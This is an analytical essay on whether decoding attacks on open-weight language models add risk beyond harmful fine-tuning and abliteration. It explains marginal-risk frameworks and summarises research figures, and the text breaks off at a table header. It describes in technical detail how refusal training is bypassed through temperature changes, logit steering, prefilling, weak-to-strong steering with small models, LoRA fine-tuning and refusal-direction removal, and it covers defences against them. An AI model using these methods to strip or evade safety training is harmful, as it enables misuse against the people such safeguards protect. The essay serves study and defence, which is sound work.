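# Do decoding attacks add risk when open-weight models can simply be fine-tuned?

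## What open weights let an attacker do, and what marginal risk means

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. An attacker who has the weights can get past that training in two broad ways. One is to change the weights, most often through harmful fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples that remove its refusals or add harmful skill. The other is a decoding attack, which leaves the weights unchanged and interferes with decoding, the procedure that picks each next piece of text from the model's output.

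Anyone judging a newly published decoding attack has to ask whether it makes anything worse if fine-tuning already works. The answer depends on how a model produces text and on what "worse" means when the attacker already has other options.

### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in that vocabulary. These numbers, the logits, are scores: the higher the logit, the likelier the token as a continuation. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

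p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which anyone running the model can choose. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model, which computes new logits. The loop repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the text.

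Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 increases the first token's lead, giving 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding 2 to the third logit before applying the formula, at a temperature of 1, raises the third token's probability from 0.09 to 0.42, level with the first. The weights are identical in all three cases. They produce the logits, and the person running the model can rewrite the ordinary code that handles every later step.

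Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Most of its abilities come from this stage, including those that could be misused, but it doesn't yet have a settled habit of refusing. In refusal training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and, for harmful requests, examples of declining, or they reward the responses that human or automated raters prefer. This adjusts the same weights so that, after a harmful request, tokens that open a refusal receive high logits and tokens that open a compliant answer receive low ones.

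The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so refusal training makes compliance rare but not impossible. The training also targets behaviour, so much of what the model learned earlier can survive it, and a model may refuse to explain something that its weights still encode.

### What the holder of the weights controls

Someone who uses a closed model through a website controls little besides the input. The company runs the generation loop on its own servers, can screen inputs and outputs, and can close the account. Someone who downloads open weights runs the loop themselves.

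Someone who holds a model's weights can word the request however they like, as any user can. They also control decoding, so they can change the temperature, add to or subtract from the logits at each step (logit steering), or fix the first tokens of the answer instead of letting the model choose them (prefilling). During a run, they can read or alter the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the input and the logits. They can also fine-tune the weights or edit them directly. One such edit, abliteration, removes the internal direction linked to refusal without ordinary training. People who don't want to do this work can look for an uncensored model, a published copy whose refusals someone else has already removed.

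Unlike the other things an attacker can change, altered weights can be passed on ready to run. A decoding attack is shared as code and also needs the original weights.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes safeguards as easier to remove from open models than from closed ones, partly because access to the weights and inference code lets malicious actors circumvent them. Inference code is the program that runs the loop above, so decoding falls under that description, though the report does not single it out. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning for harmful uses, removing code meant to prevent them, and undoing earlier safety training, but does not name decoding. It adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do any of this, and that the concern is with highly motivated actors.

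Release is also permanent. In the 2025 edition, Bengio notes that a model with 405 billion parameters fits on a USB stick. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users but does little to stop anyone who kept a copy.

### The risk of a release and the risk of one more attack

Marginal risk is the harm that something adds beyond what the available alternatives allow. The term entered the debate over open weights mainly as a way to judge releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper follows an earlier policy brief that, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), urged practitioners to think in terms of marginal risk.

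Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk in six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then establishes how much of the risk exists without open models and what defences are already in place. Next, the analyst presents evidence that open models add risk, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

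Two of their own cases show how much marginal risk depends on the baseline. Attackers looking for software vulnerabilities already had automated tools, so in early 2024 open models seemed to add little. Photoshop could already produce sexualised images of real people, but an open image model fine-tuned on a particular person makes this far easier for a non-expert, and they judged the added risk considerable. The finding on software vulnerabilities was about the models of that time and should not be applied to current ones.

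In January 2025, Bengio reported a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness, but complained that most research did not measure it for open models. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep the concept but stress that it is hard to apply because the downstream effect of a release depends heavily on context. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same complaint about missing baselines and states that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities.

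All of this compares releasing a model with not releasing it. A decoding attack on an open-weight model comes after the release, so its marginal risk depends on what an attacker can do with it that they couldn't do without it. Releasing a very capable model might add a great deal of risk even if a tenth method of getting past its refusals adds none.

A working definition for the second question is this. For a given attacker, an attack adds the value of the best option with it minus the value of the best option without it:

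added value = max(value of every option, including the new attack) − max(value of every option except the new attack)

An option's "value" here means how far it gets the attacker towards their goal, after subtracting for the money, skill and time it takes and the risk of discovery. As an invented example on a scale from 0 to 1, a downloaded uncensored copy might be worth 0.85 to some attacker, fine-tuning 0.80 and a decoding attack 0.82.

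| Alternatives to the decoding attack | Best option without it | Best option with it | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored copy and fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The attack works equally well in every row, and only the attacker's alternatives change. The zero in the last row assumes that the attacker has no alternatives. If a web search would get them to 0.30, the attack's added value drops to 0.52, which is the earlier point about older technology.

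The definition considers one attacker at a time because attackers have different options. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a related argument, that a company may weaken its safeguards once a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. For misuse risk to stay the same, they write, bad actors must know about the alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

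These conditions apply to attacks with little change. An attacker who has never heard of uncensored copies and cannot fine-tune belongs in the bottom row of the table, whatever experts can do. Combined attacks need their own row. If altered decoding on top of an uncensored copy were worth 0.90, the decoding attack would add 0.05, even though it is worth less than the copy when used alone. However, closing one route often just moves people to another. Gomes (2026) argues this about model access in general in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, claiming that restrictions without governed alternatives push use towards channels that nobody audits. The evidence comes largely from chip smuggling and unapproved workplace tools, so it is suggestive at best for attackers.

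Estimating risk from one attacker's gain requires adding up the gains across attackers and accounting for the harm each would do. The result should be an absolute difference, because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

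### The shifting baseline

The standard objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves, because each release becomes part of what the next one is compared against. If each model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than those already available, a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a level of risk nobody would have accepted at the start. The literature calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

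*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it directly to open weights, and calls comparison with a developer's previous open release "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), baselines also differ between developers, which makes a rise in total risk harder to spot.

An exchange on the LessWrong forum, under the post *marginal risk is bs*, uses an example of three AI developers, each 80 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2 percent. With only two of the developers, it would be 96 percent, so each can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points.

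Companies reason this way, at least on paper. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's version required it to confirm the rival's lapse rigorously, announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The brief compares the general argument to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can say that its own negligence made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

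The usual reply is to keep measuring marginal risk but add a fixed limit. In the 2025 edition, Bengio argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable threshold of tolerable risk and then judge increments against it. Better defences and a more resilient society could also keep the increments small as capabilities grow. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers should state whether they compare a model with a world that has only, say, 2023 technology or with one that includes the riskiest models already available. A 2023 baseline does not drift as new models are released, and neither does the kind of limit that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in its members' frameworks, which is a threshold at which a developer may pause deployment or further development until mitigations are in place.

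This seems right, but it depends on somebody setting the limit and keeping to it under competitive pressure. Estimating total risk is also harder than comparing two models, which is largely why people turned to marginal risk.

For a single attack on a model already in circulation, the objection has less force. Nobody can recall the weights or the uncensored copies, so counting them among the attacker's options doesn't excuse anyone's decision to release. The objection regains its force when a developer plans the next model. For the attacker with all three options, removing only fine-tuning or only the decoding attack changes nothing, and removing only the uncensored copy leaves the attacker 0.03 worse off. Removing all three leaves the attacker 0.85 worse off. A developer who skips each defence because the other routes stay open will end up with no defences, even though the marginal argument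 was sound at every step.

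## How decoding attacks work and how often they succeed

Refusal training makes compliant answers rare but doesn't remove them, and every decoding attack makes them likely again. Attackers can change the sampler's settings, raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, write the opening of the answer themselves, or steer a large model with the difference between two small models' predictions. The methods differ mainly in what the attacker has to supply. Anyone can raise the temperature, while steering works best with a small model that already complies.

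Researchers usually test these attacks on lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench (520 requests) and MaliciousInstruct (100), and report the attack success rate, the share of requests that get an answer judged harmful. Some teams count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, while others ask another language model to judge. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a prompt-based attack on a derivative of Llama 2 had an 81% success rate by the first method and 24% by the second.

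### Changed sampler settings

Besides a temperature, the sampler that draws each token usually has a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, however small their probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose the first token of an answer has a 0.97 probability of refusing, 0.02 of complying and 0.01 of doing something else. Doubling the temperature raises the chance of compliance to about one in nine. An attacker who leaves the temperature alone and samples fifty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one compliant opening. Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 removes that chance, because the refusal token's probability alone exceeds 0.9, so the other tokens are excluded. With top-k sampling at k = 2, the compliant token can still be sampled.

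*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) reports the same difference in a real model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A search for harmful answers succeeded on more than 90% of requests under every top-k setting, and on notably fewer under top-p. The search had a time limit, so these figures measure how often it could find a harmful answer in that time. A single sampled answer would be harmful less often.

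The best comparison of sampler settings with other attacks is in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper reproduces an attack that Huang and colleagues published in 2023, which tries many settings on each request and keeps the answer that an automatic scorer rates highest. The reproduction tried 20 temperatures, 9 values of k and 20 values of p, scored separately for each type of setting. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with the best temperature, 96% with the best k and 95% with the best p. The rates for the 70-billion-parameter model were lower, at 80%, 62% and 61%.

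Those numbers overstate the harm. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so even a vague or garbled answer could count. They also asked GPT-4 to rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The 70B model's answers averaged between 1.13 and 1.75 under the three families of settings, compared with 1.00 without an attack. An attacker who changes only the sampler could therefore get past most of the large model's refusals and still get little useful information.

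The attack's success also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attack's inventors reported no success when Llama 2 ran with its safety-focused system prompt. This prompt offers little protection for open-weight models, since whoever runs the model can leave it out.

### Raised or lowered logits

An attacker who wants a particular token doesn't have to wait for the sampler to draw it. Zhang and colleagues add a number to that token's logit before the softmax:

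z′ = z + δ · m

Here z is the list of logits, m is a list with a 1 at the chosen token and a 0 everywhere else, and δ is a positive number. In the example above, refusal is 48.5 times as likely as compliance, so adding about 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 48.5) to the compliance logit makes the two equally likely. A much larger δ makes the chosen token practically certain.

Someone who forced the word at every position would be writing the answer themselves, which doesn't help if they don't know what it should say. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced only an agreeable opening and, later in the answer, certain single words. Whenever the model was about to produce a word from a short list of negative ones, they forced its opposite.

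They tested four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on AdvBench. With another language model as the judge, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests for Vicuna, 87% for ChatGLM2, 89% for Marcoroni and 69% for the Llama 2 derivative. Asking the models in the prompt to begin with an agreeable phrase succeeded on 87%, 54%, 64% and 24%, respectively, so on Vicuna the attack did only four percentage points better than the prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Vicuna's 13B version answered 85% of the AdvBench requests with no attack.

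A forced opening often fails when used alone, because the model can agree in its first words and decline in the next sentence. Even with the negative words reversed, using a one-word opening cut the success rate from 87% to 56% on ChatGLM2 and from 69% to 33% on the Llama 2 derivative. Zhao and colleagues later mistakenly cited the derivative's 33% as the figure for Llama 2 itself.

Attackers can also suppress late refusals by lowering the logits of words associated with declining at every step, which makes it hard for the model to refuse anywhere in the answer. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) combined this with a forced opening and tested it on AdvBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The combination succeeded on 93% of requests for the 7B Llama 2 chat model, 89% for the 3B Llama 3.2 and 95% for the 7B Mistral. When asked directly, the same models gave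 harmful answers to 0%, 6% and 36% of requests. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 results because it includes a baseline for each model and a judge that reads the content, though all three models are small.

### Prefilling

Prefilling forces the opening of an answer without modifying the logits. Once the attacker has supplied the first k tokens, success depends on the probability of the rest of the answer given the request and those tokens, rather than the probability of the whole answer given the request alone.

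Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how often a model continues a harmful answer when given its opening tokens. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to write harmful answers to 330 requests, then had the 7B Llama 2 chat model continue each one from its first few tokens. The attack succeeded 42% of the time with five tokens, 52% with ten, 56% with twenty and 57% with forty, so most of the effect came from the first few tokens.

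The experiment took each opening from a finished harmful answer to the same request, which an attacker may not have. Zhao and colleagues object to prefilling more generally, arguing that someone has to write an opening to suit each request and that a large model may still refuse after a carefully written one. Later work has weakened the second point. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports near-perfect success on most of the recent models it covers when the attacker can choose among all the strategies it tests.

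### Steering a large model with two small ones

Zhao and colleagues' own attack replaces the handwritten opening with a pair of small models. One is an ordinary small chat model that refuses harmful requests. The other is a version of it that doesn't, usually because someone has fine-tuned it on harmful examples. At each step, all three models read the same text and produce their probabilities for the next token. The attacker then adjusts the large model's probabilities according to how the two small ones differ:

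p_attacked(y) = (1/Z) · p_strong(y) · [p_unsafe(y) / p_safe(y)]^α

Here y is a candidate token, p_strong is the large model's probability for it, and p_unsafe and p_safe are the two small models' probabilities for it. The exponent α sets how strongly the small models shift the large model's probabilities. Z is the sum of the adjusted values over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

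In an illustrative example with three invented tokens, the large model and the safe small model both assign a high probability to refusing, while the unsafe small model assigns a high probability to complying.

| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Safe small model | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe small model | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Ratio, unsafe to safe | 0.053 | 23.5 | 1 |
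| Large model × ratio | 0.051 | 0.470 | 0.010 |
| Result with α = 1 | 0.096 | 0.885 | 0.019 |
| Result with α = 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.991 | 0.004 |

With α at 1, the large model's compliance rate rises from 2% to almost 90%. Raising α to 1.5 brings it to 99%. The value for "Other" doesn't change until the final division because the small models assign it the same probability.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the attack amounts to adding α times the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. This is logit steering without a word list, since the small models determine which tokens to push and by how much. Dividing by the safe small model's probabilities cancels whatever the two small models have in common, such as equal ignorance of chemistry. The three models must share a vocabulary, which in practice often means they come from the same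 family.

### Why a small push is enough

In the example, the small models' predictions differ sharply at a single token. If they differed as sharply at every token, the unsafe small model would determine the answer, and the attacker would get only small-model quality. That doesn't happen because refusal training mostly changes how answers begin.

The standard measure of how far two models' predictions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

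KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. It is about 2.7 for the two small models in the table. Zhao and colleagues computed the divergence between the 7B Llama 2 chat model and an unsafe version of that model at each position in 500 answers of up to 256 tokens. The unsafe model generated the answers, and the safe model was given the same text. The divergence was highest at the first tokens and then declined. Even at the start, the two models had about half of their ten most likely tokens in common, and the overlap later rose above 60%.

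They also found that the safe 13B model diverged from the unsafe 7B model more than the safe 7B model did, and took this as a sign that stronger models resist harmful requests better. The larger divergence could equally be because 13B and 7B models make different predictions about most things.

Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Google's Gemma by comparing each chat model with the base model it was trained from, and called it shallow safety alignment. The Llama 2 chat model opened with one of two stock phrases in 96% of cases. Even base models, which have had no refusal training, mostly avoided harmful answers when the researchers started their answers with such a phrase. The 7B Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of requests, but to between 2% and 16% when its answer began with a prefilled refusal, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, the rate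 fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. Models learn from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal normally goes on refusing, so refusal training has to do little more than make that opening likely.

Training can stop there because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is 1, and the model looks safe on every ordinary test. Qi and colleagues point out that neither main training method corrects this. One method trains on example answers, and people who write those don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then apologise. The other rewards or penalises answers that the model itself produces, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that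 would be penalised.

Shallow refusal explains why all four kinds of attack work. Changing the sampler settings occasionally produces an answer without the refusal opening, while raising logits or prefilling replaces that opening. Steering changes the large model's probabilities a lot for the first few tokens and very little after that. For example, if the large model later gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the safe small model might give them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and the unsafe one 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. The unsafe-to-safe ratios are then 1.04, 0.95 and 1. With α at 1, multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. These are close to the large model's original probabilities, and the content that follows comes from its knowledge.

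Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*. They treat refusal training as a systematic error in next-token prediction and ask how best to correct it using the small models. Under some idealised assumptions, Zhao and colleagues' formula with α = 1 is the optimal correction for the usual measure of forecasting error. The guaranteed improvement equals the KL divergence between the two small models' predictions, so it is zero wherever those predictions are the same.

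Changing the first token doesn't always produce a harmful answer, though. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) describes an attack that alters single characters in the request until the model no longer favours refusing at the first token. Of the 167 answers in which this worked, 48% contained harmful content, with the share ranging from 29% to 65% across four models. In the other cases, the model avoided harm later in the answer. The first token matters most for refusal, but some models can also refuse later, and an attack that acts only on the opening doesn't remove that ability.

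The same weakness makes harmful fine-tuning easy. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples and found that this changed its first few output tokens the most. After six training steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 88%. Fine-tuning and decoding attacks mostly undo the same shallow safety training, which is one reason to expect similar success rates.

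### How well steering worked

Zhao and colleagues tested steering mainly on Llama 2 chat models from 2023. They fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 published harmful examples that didn't overlap with their test requests, then used it together with the original 7B model to steer the 13B and 70B versions. They reported the success rate and a harm score from a model trained on human preferences, where higher means more harmful. The table gives their AdvBench results, with α set to 1.5 for steering with the fine-tuned model.

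| Model and method | Success rate | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, no attack | 1.3% | 1.12 |
| 70B, no attack | 0.2% | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned 7B on its own | 96.5% | 3.36 |
| 13B, steered with an untuned base model | 39.8% | 3.07 |
| 70B, steered with an untuned base model | 35.7% | 3.11 |
| 13B, steered with the fine-tuned 7B | 99.4% | 3.85 |
| 70B, steered with the fine-tuned 7B | 99.2% | 3.90 |
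| 13B, fine-tuned directly | 93.7% | 3.73 |

The base model results are the most informative because a base model has no refusal training, so an attacker can use one as the unsafe small model without fine-tuning anything. But the success rate on the 70B model then drops from 99.2% to 35.7%, which is lower than changing the sampler settings achieved on the same model. Zhao and colleagues call this result high, which seems generous. Base and chat models differ in many ways besides willingness to comply, so the ratio of the small models' probabilities probably reflects much that is unrelated to refusal.

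The harm scores for these rows are far above those for the sampler settings (3.11 against 1.84 at most on the 70B model). GPT-4's average rating for the base-model attack on the 70B model was 3.36 out of 5. If 64% of the answers were refusals and each scored 1, as the unattacked model's did, the average could not exceed 2.43. Either the ratings cover only the successful answers or the search for refusal phrases counted many harmful answers as refusals, so the 35.7% figure is rough.

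The strongest version of steering thus includes a fine-tuning attack, because someone first has to remove the refusals from a small model. That model alone answers 96.5% of the requests. Steering then lets the attacker use the larger model, which explains the rise in harm score from 3.36 to 3.90. The attacker doesn't have to fine-tune the larger model, but each answer takes about 20% more computation on the 70B model. With a 1.3B guide instead of the 7B one, the success rate on the 70B model fell to 74%.

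On the 13B model, steering succeeded on 99.4% of the 520 requests and direct fine-tuning on 93.7%, a difference of about 30 requests. The harm scores were nearly the same (3.85 and 3.73), and on the 13B version of Vicuna the fine-tuned model's score was slightly higher (4.38 against 4.31). Steering also had the advantage of an α of 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the small models. Zhao and colleagues compared it with only one fine-tuning recipe, which used 100 examples, and only at 13B. A more determined attacker could have trained for longer or on more data. The results support the claim that steering can match a modest fine-tuning attack, but they provide little evidence about how it compares with the best one.

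Some of the other headline figures mean less than they seem to. Steering reached a 100% success rate on Vicuna and on the 20B model InternLM, but the unattacked models already answered 85% and 92% of the requests. In the human check, two people each rated the same 100 answers. They agreed with the automatic detector on whether every attack had succeeded, but their harmfulness ratings correlated with the automatic scores at only 0.43 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues call these correlations strong, though moderate would be fairer.

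Results on newer models are mixed. The same team reported a success rate above 95% on MaliciousInstruct for the 70B version of Llama 3, steered with a jailbroken 8B model. When Lu and colleagues tried the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with more elaborate safety training, the success rate with Zhao and colleagues' formula stayed below 30%. This is partly because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. If one small model gives a token a chance of one in ten thousand and the other gives it one in a million, the token gets a hundredfold boost, though both numbers may be noise. Lu and colleagues changed the rule to boost tokens more cautiously, and the success rate on gpt-oss-120b rose to the small unsafe model's own rate.

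That small model was a downloaded, uncensored copy of gpt-oss-20b, so the attack still relied on somebody having removed a model's refusals. Its success rate was no higher than the copy's would have been on its own. Any advantage has to come from the larger model's better answers.

### Training refusals to go deeper

If shallow refusal is the cause, deeper refusal training should help. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B Llama 2 chat model further on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of prefilling fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The success rate of changing sampler settings fell from 55% to 11% on one set of requests and from 84% to 1% on another. The model's score in a standard comparison of helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

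These gains shrink against an attacker who interferes throughout the answer. Rachidy and colleagues argue that someone who can suppress a refusal at the first token can also suppress it at the fiftieth. When they trained Llama 2 by Qi and colleagues' method, the success rate of their combined attack fell only from 93% to 59%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simpler defence, which trained the 13B model away from 200 harmful answers. It cut the success rate of sampler attacks by 20 to 40 percentage points but that of steering attacks by only 5 to 10.

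Rachidy and colleagues propose an alternative that does not rely on refusals. They trained models to begin agreeably and then give harmless information on a related subject, so that a request about stealing from a museum produces an account of museum security. Penalising refusal words has little effect on these answers because they contain none. The success rate of the team's attack fell to 35% on Llama 2, 9% on Llama 3.2 and 13% on Mistral. The result depends on the training method, since another widely used method left the rate on Llama 3.2 at 73% with the same data. The team also tested only one attack, and an attacker who knew about the defence could design another.

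Current models are still usually described as having shallow refusal. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) calls it a known property of language models, and proposes training a model to assess the request first and then produce an explicit decision that governs the rest of the answer. The trained model then differs from the untrained one across the assessment, with the largest difference near the decision. This removes the fragile opening phrase, but someone who controls decoding can still interfere at the assessment and decision positions.

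All these defences are also stored in weights that the attacker holds. Qi and colleagues found that their more deeply trained model was harder to corrupt by accident but still vulnerable to deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data.

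## The alternatives and their cost

Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune or abliterate the model once, or download an uncensored copy, and then use ordinary decoding without having to get past refusals in every answer. To add risk, a decoding attack has to cost less or work better than all three.

### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the training program computes how improbable the model finds each example answer and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is:

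L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the request and y_t is the t-th token of the example answer. The lower the probability the model gives y_t, the larger the gradient on the logits. The slope of the loss with respect to y_t's logit is p − 1, where p is the model's probability for y_t. For every other token, the slope is that token's probability.

Suppose again that a model gives refusing a probability of 0.97 as the first token and complying 0.02. If the example answer complies, the slopes are −0.98 for complying and +0.97 for refusing, so training raises the complying logit and lowers the refusing logit almost as strongly as it can. Ten words later, the model may already give the example's token a probability of 0.60, which makes the slope −0.40. That slope is still substantial, but later tokens differ between examples, so their effects partly cancel. The first token's effect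 adds up because it is the same in every example.

This is one reason why little data is enough. Another is that the model can already produce the content, so fine-tuning only has to stop the refusals. Zhao and colleagues write that 100 harmful examples can almost destroy a model's safety training, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' result with the same number. Gomes cites a 2024 result in which ten examples were enough, both on Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

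The attacker doesn't need to change every weight either. A common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, the two together contain about 131,000, or 0.2% as many. The number of columns in B is the rank of the change, roughly how many independent ways it can alter the layer's output. A low-rank change can't teach a model much new material, but it can reverse an existing behavior.

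Lermen and colleagues used this method in 2023 to undo the safety training of the 70B Llama 2 chat model. Toh and Jain put the cost at under $200 of computing. This low cost weakens the main argument for steering, which Zhao and colleagues justify on the grounds that fine-tuning a 70B model is resource-intensive.

Fine-tuning a model to add harmful skills takes more and better data than fine-tuning it to remove refusals. OpenAI tried adding such skills to its own gpt-oss models to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. A decoding attack that only changes how tokens are chosen can't add skills the model lacks.

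Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so defences can at best make this onerous. In a November 2025 update to his report, Bengio notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has also reversed training designed to resist such changes.

### Abliteration

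Abliteration relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues, published in 2024, about how chat models represent refusal. A model processes text in layers, and at each token position it keeps a list of numbers, a vector, that every layer reads and adds to. The researchers compared the average vector for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones:

r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

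Here h is the model's vector at a chosen layer, and r is the refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) summarises the evidence for this direction. Across 13 chat models, adding r to the vectors caused refusals and removing r suppressed them. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between r and refusal.

Removing a direction from a vector is a projection. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The part of h that lies along r̂ is (r̂ · h) r̂, and subtracting it leaves everything else in place:

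h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

As a two-dimensional example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of h to remove is 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6). That leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r̂ is zero.

Someone could do this subtraction at every step while the model runs. Abliteration builds it into the weights instead, by changing each matrix W that writes to the vector:

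W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

For any input x, the new output W′x equals Wx minus its component along the refusal direction r̂, so the matrix can no longer output anything in that direction. The result is an ordinary model file that runs in ordinary software. According to Young, the procedure needs a few hundred prompts and one GPU.

The edit leaves most behaviour intact because it removes only one of the thousands of dimensions in a model's vectors. Young also cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up about 3% of a model's parameters and are separate from those that make it useful. The separation isn't perfect, because the estimated direction also contains some of what harmless requests have in common. Removing that part damages other behaviour, so later variants subtract it from the direction first or restore the original scale of the weights.

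Researchers also disagree about whether refusal is a single direction. Some have found several, and methods that remove more than one can suppress more refusals, but removing each extra direction reduces the model's capacity. Other teams found that different refusal directions had nearly the same effect when used to steer a model.

A newer method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), fits a low-rank change to each matrix without looking for a direction. The change is meant to make the layer's outputs for harmful requests resemble its outputs for harmless ones, while leaving the latter unchanged. Its developer claims that the original method usually uncensors older models easily but tends to fail on the latest generation, where ARA does best.

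*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) compares abliteration with prefilling, a decoding attack. Abliteration alone raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B above 70% on three sets of harmful requests, and above 90% on two of them. It was much more effective than prefilling, though better-chosen openings for the responses might have narrowed the gap. On smaller models, combining the two could work significantly better than using either alone, so prefilling can help even an attacker who has already edited the weights.

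### Whether newer models are harder to abliterate

If recent safety training resisted these edits, decoding attacks would become more useful as models improved. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer releases, four with 22 to 32 billion parameters and one smaller. The same automated tool applied three or four direction-based methods and ARA to each model, trying 100 variants of each edit. It then chose the variant with the fewest refusals among those whose first-token probabilities on harmless requests stayed close enough to the original model's.

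Young measured how often each edited model still refused 972 harmful requests not used in the search. The requests came from four public test sets and a collection of malicious-code requests that Young compiled, and an automatic judge labelled the answers. The middle columns of the table show how many percentage points higher the newer model's refusal rate was than the older model's. The last column shows the refusal rates of the older and newer models, each after the method that worked best on it.

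| Release pair | Before editing | After direction-based methods (average) | After ARA | Lowest refusal rate, older → newer |
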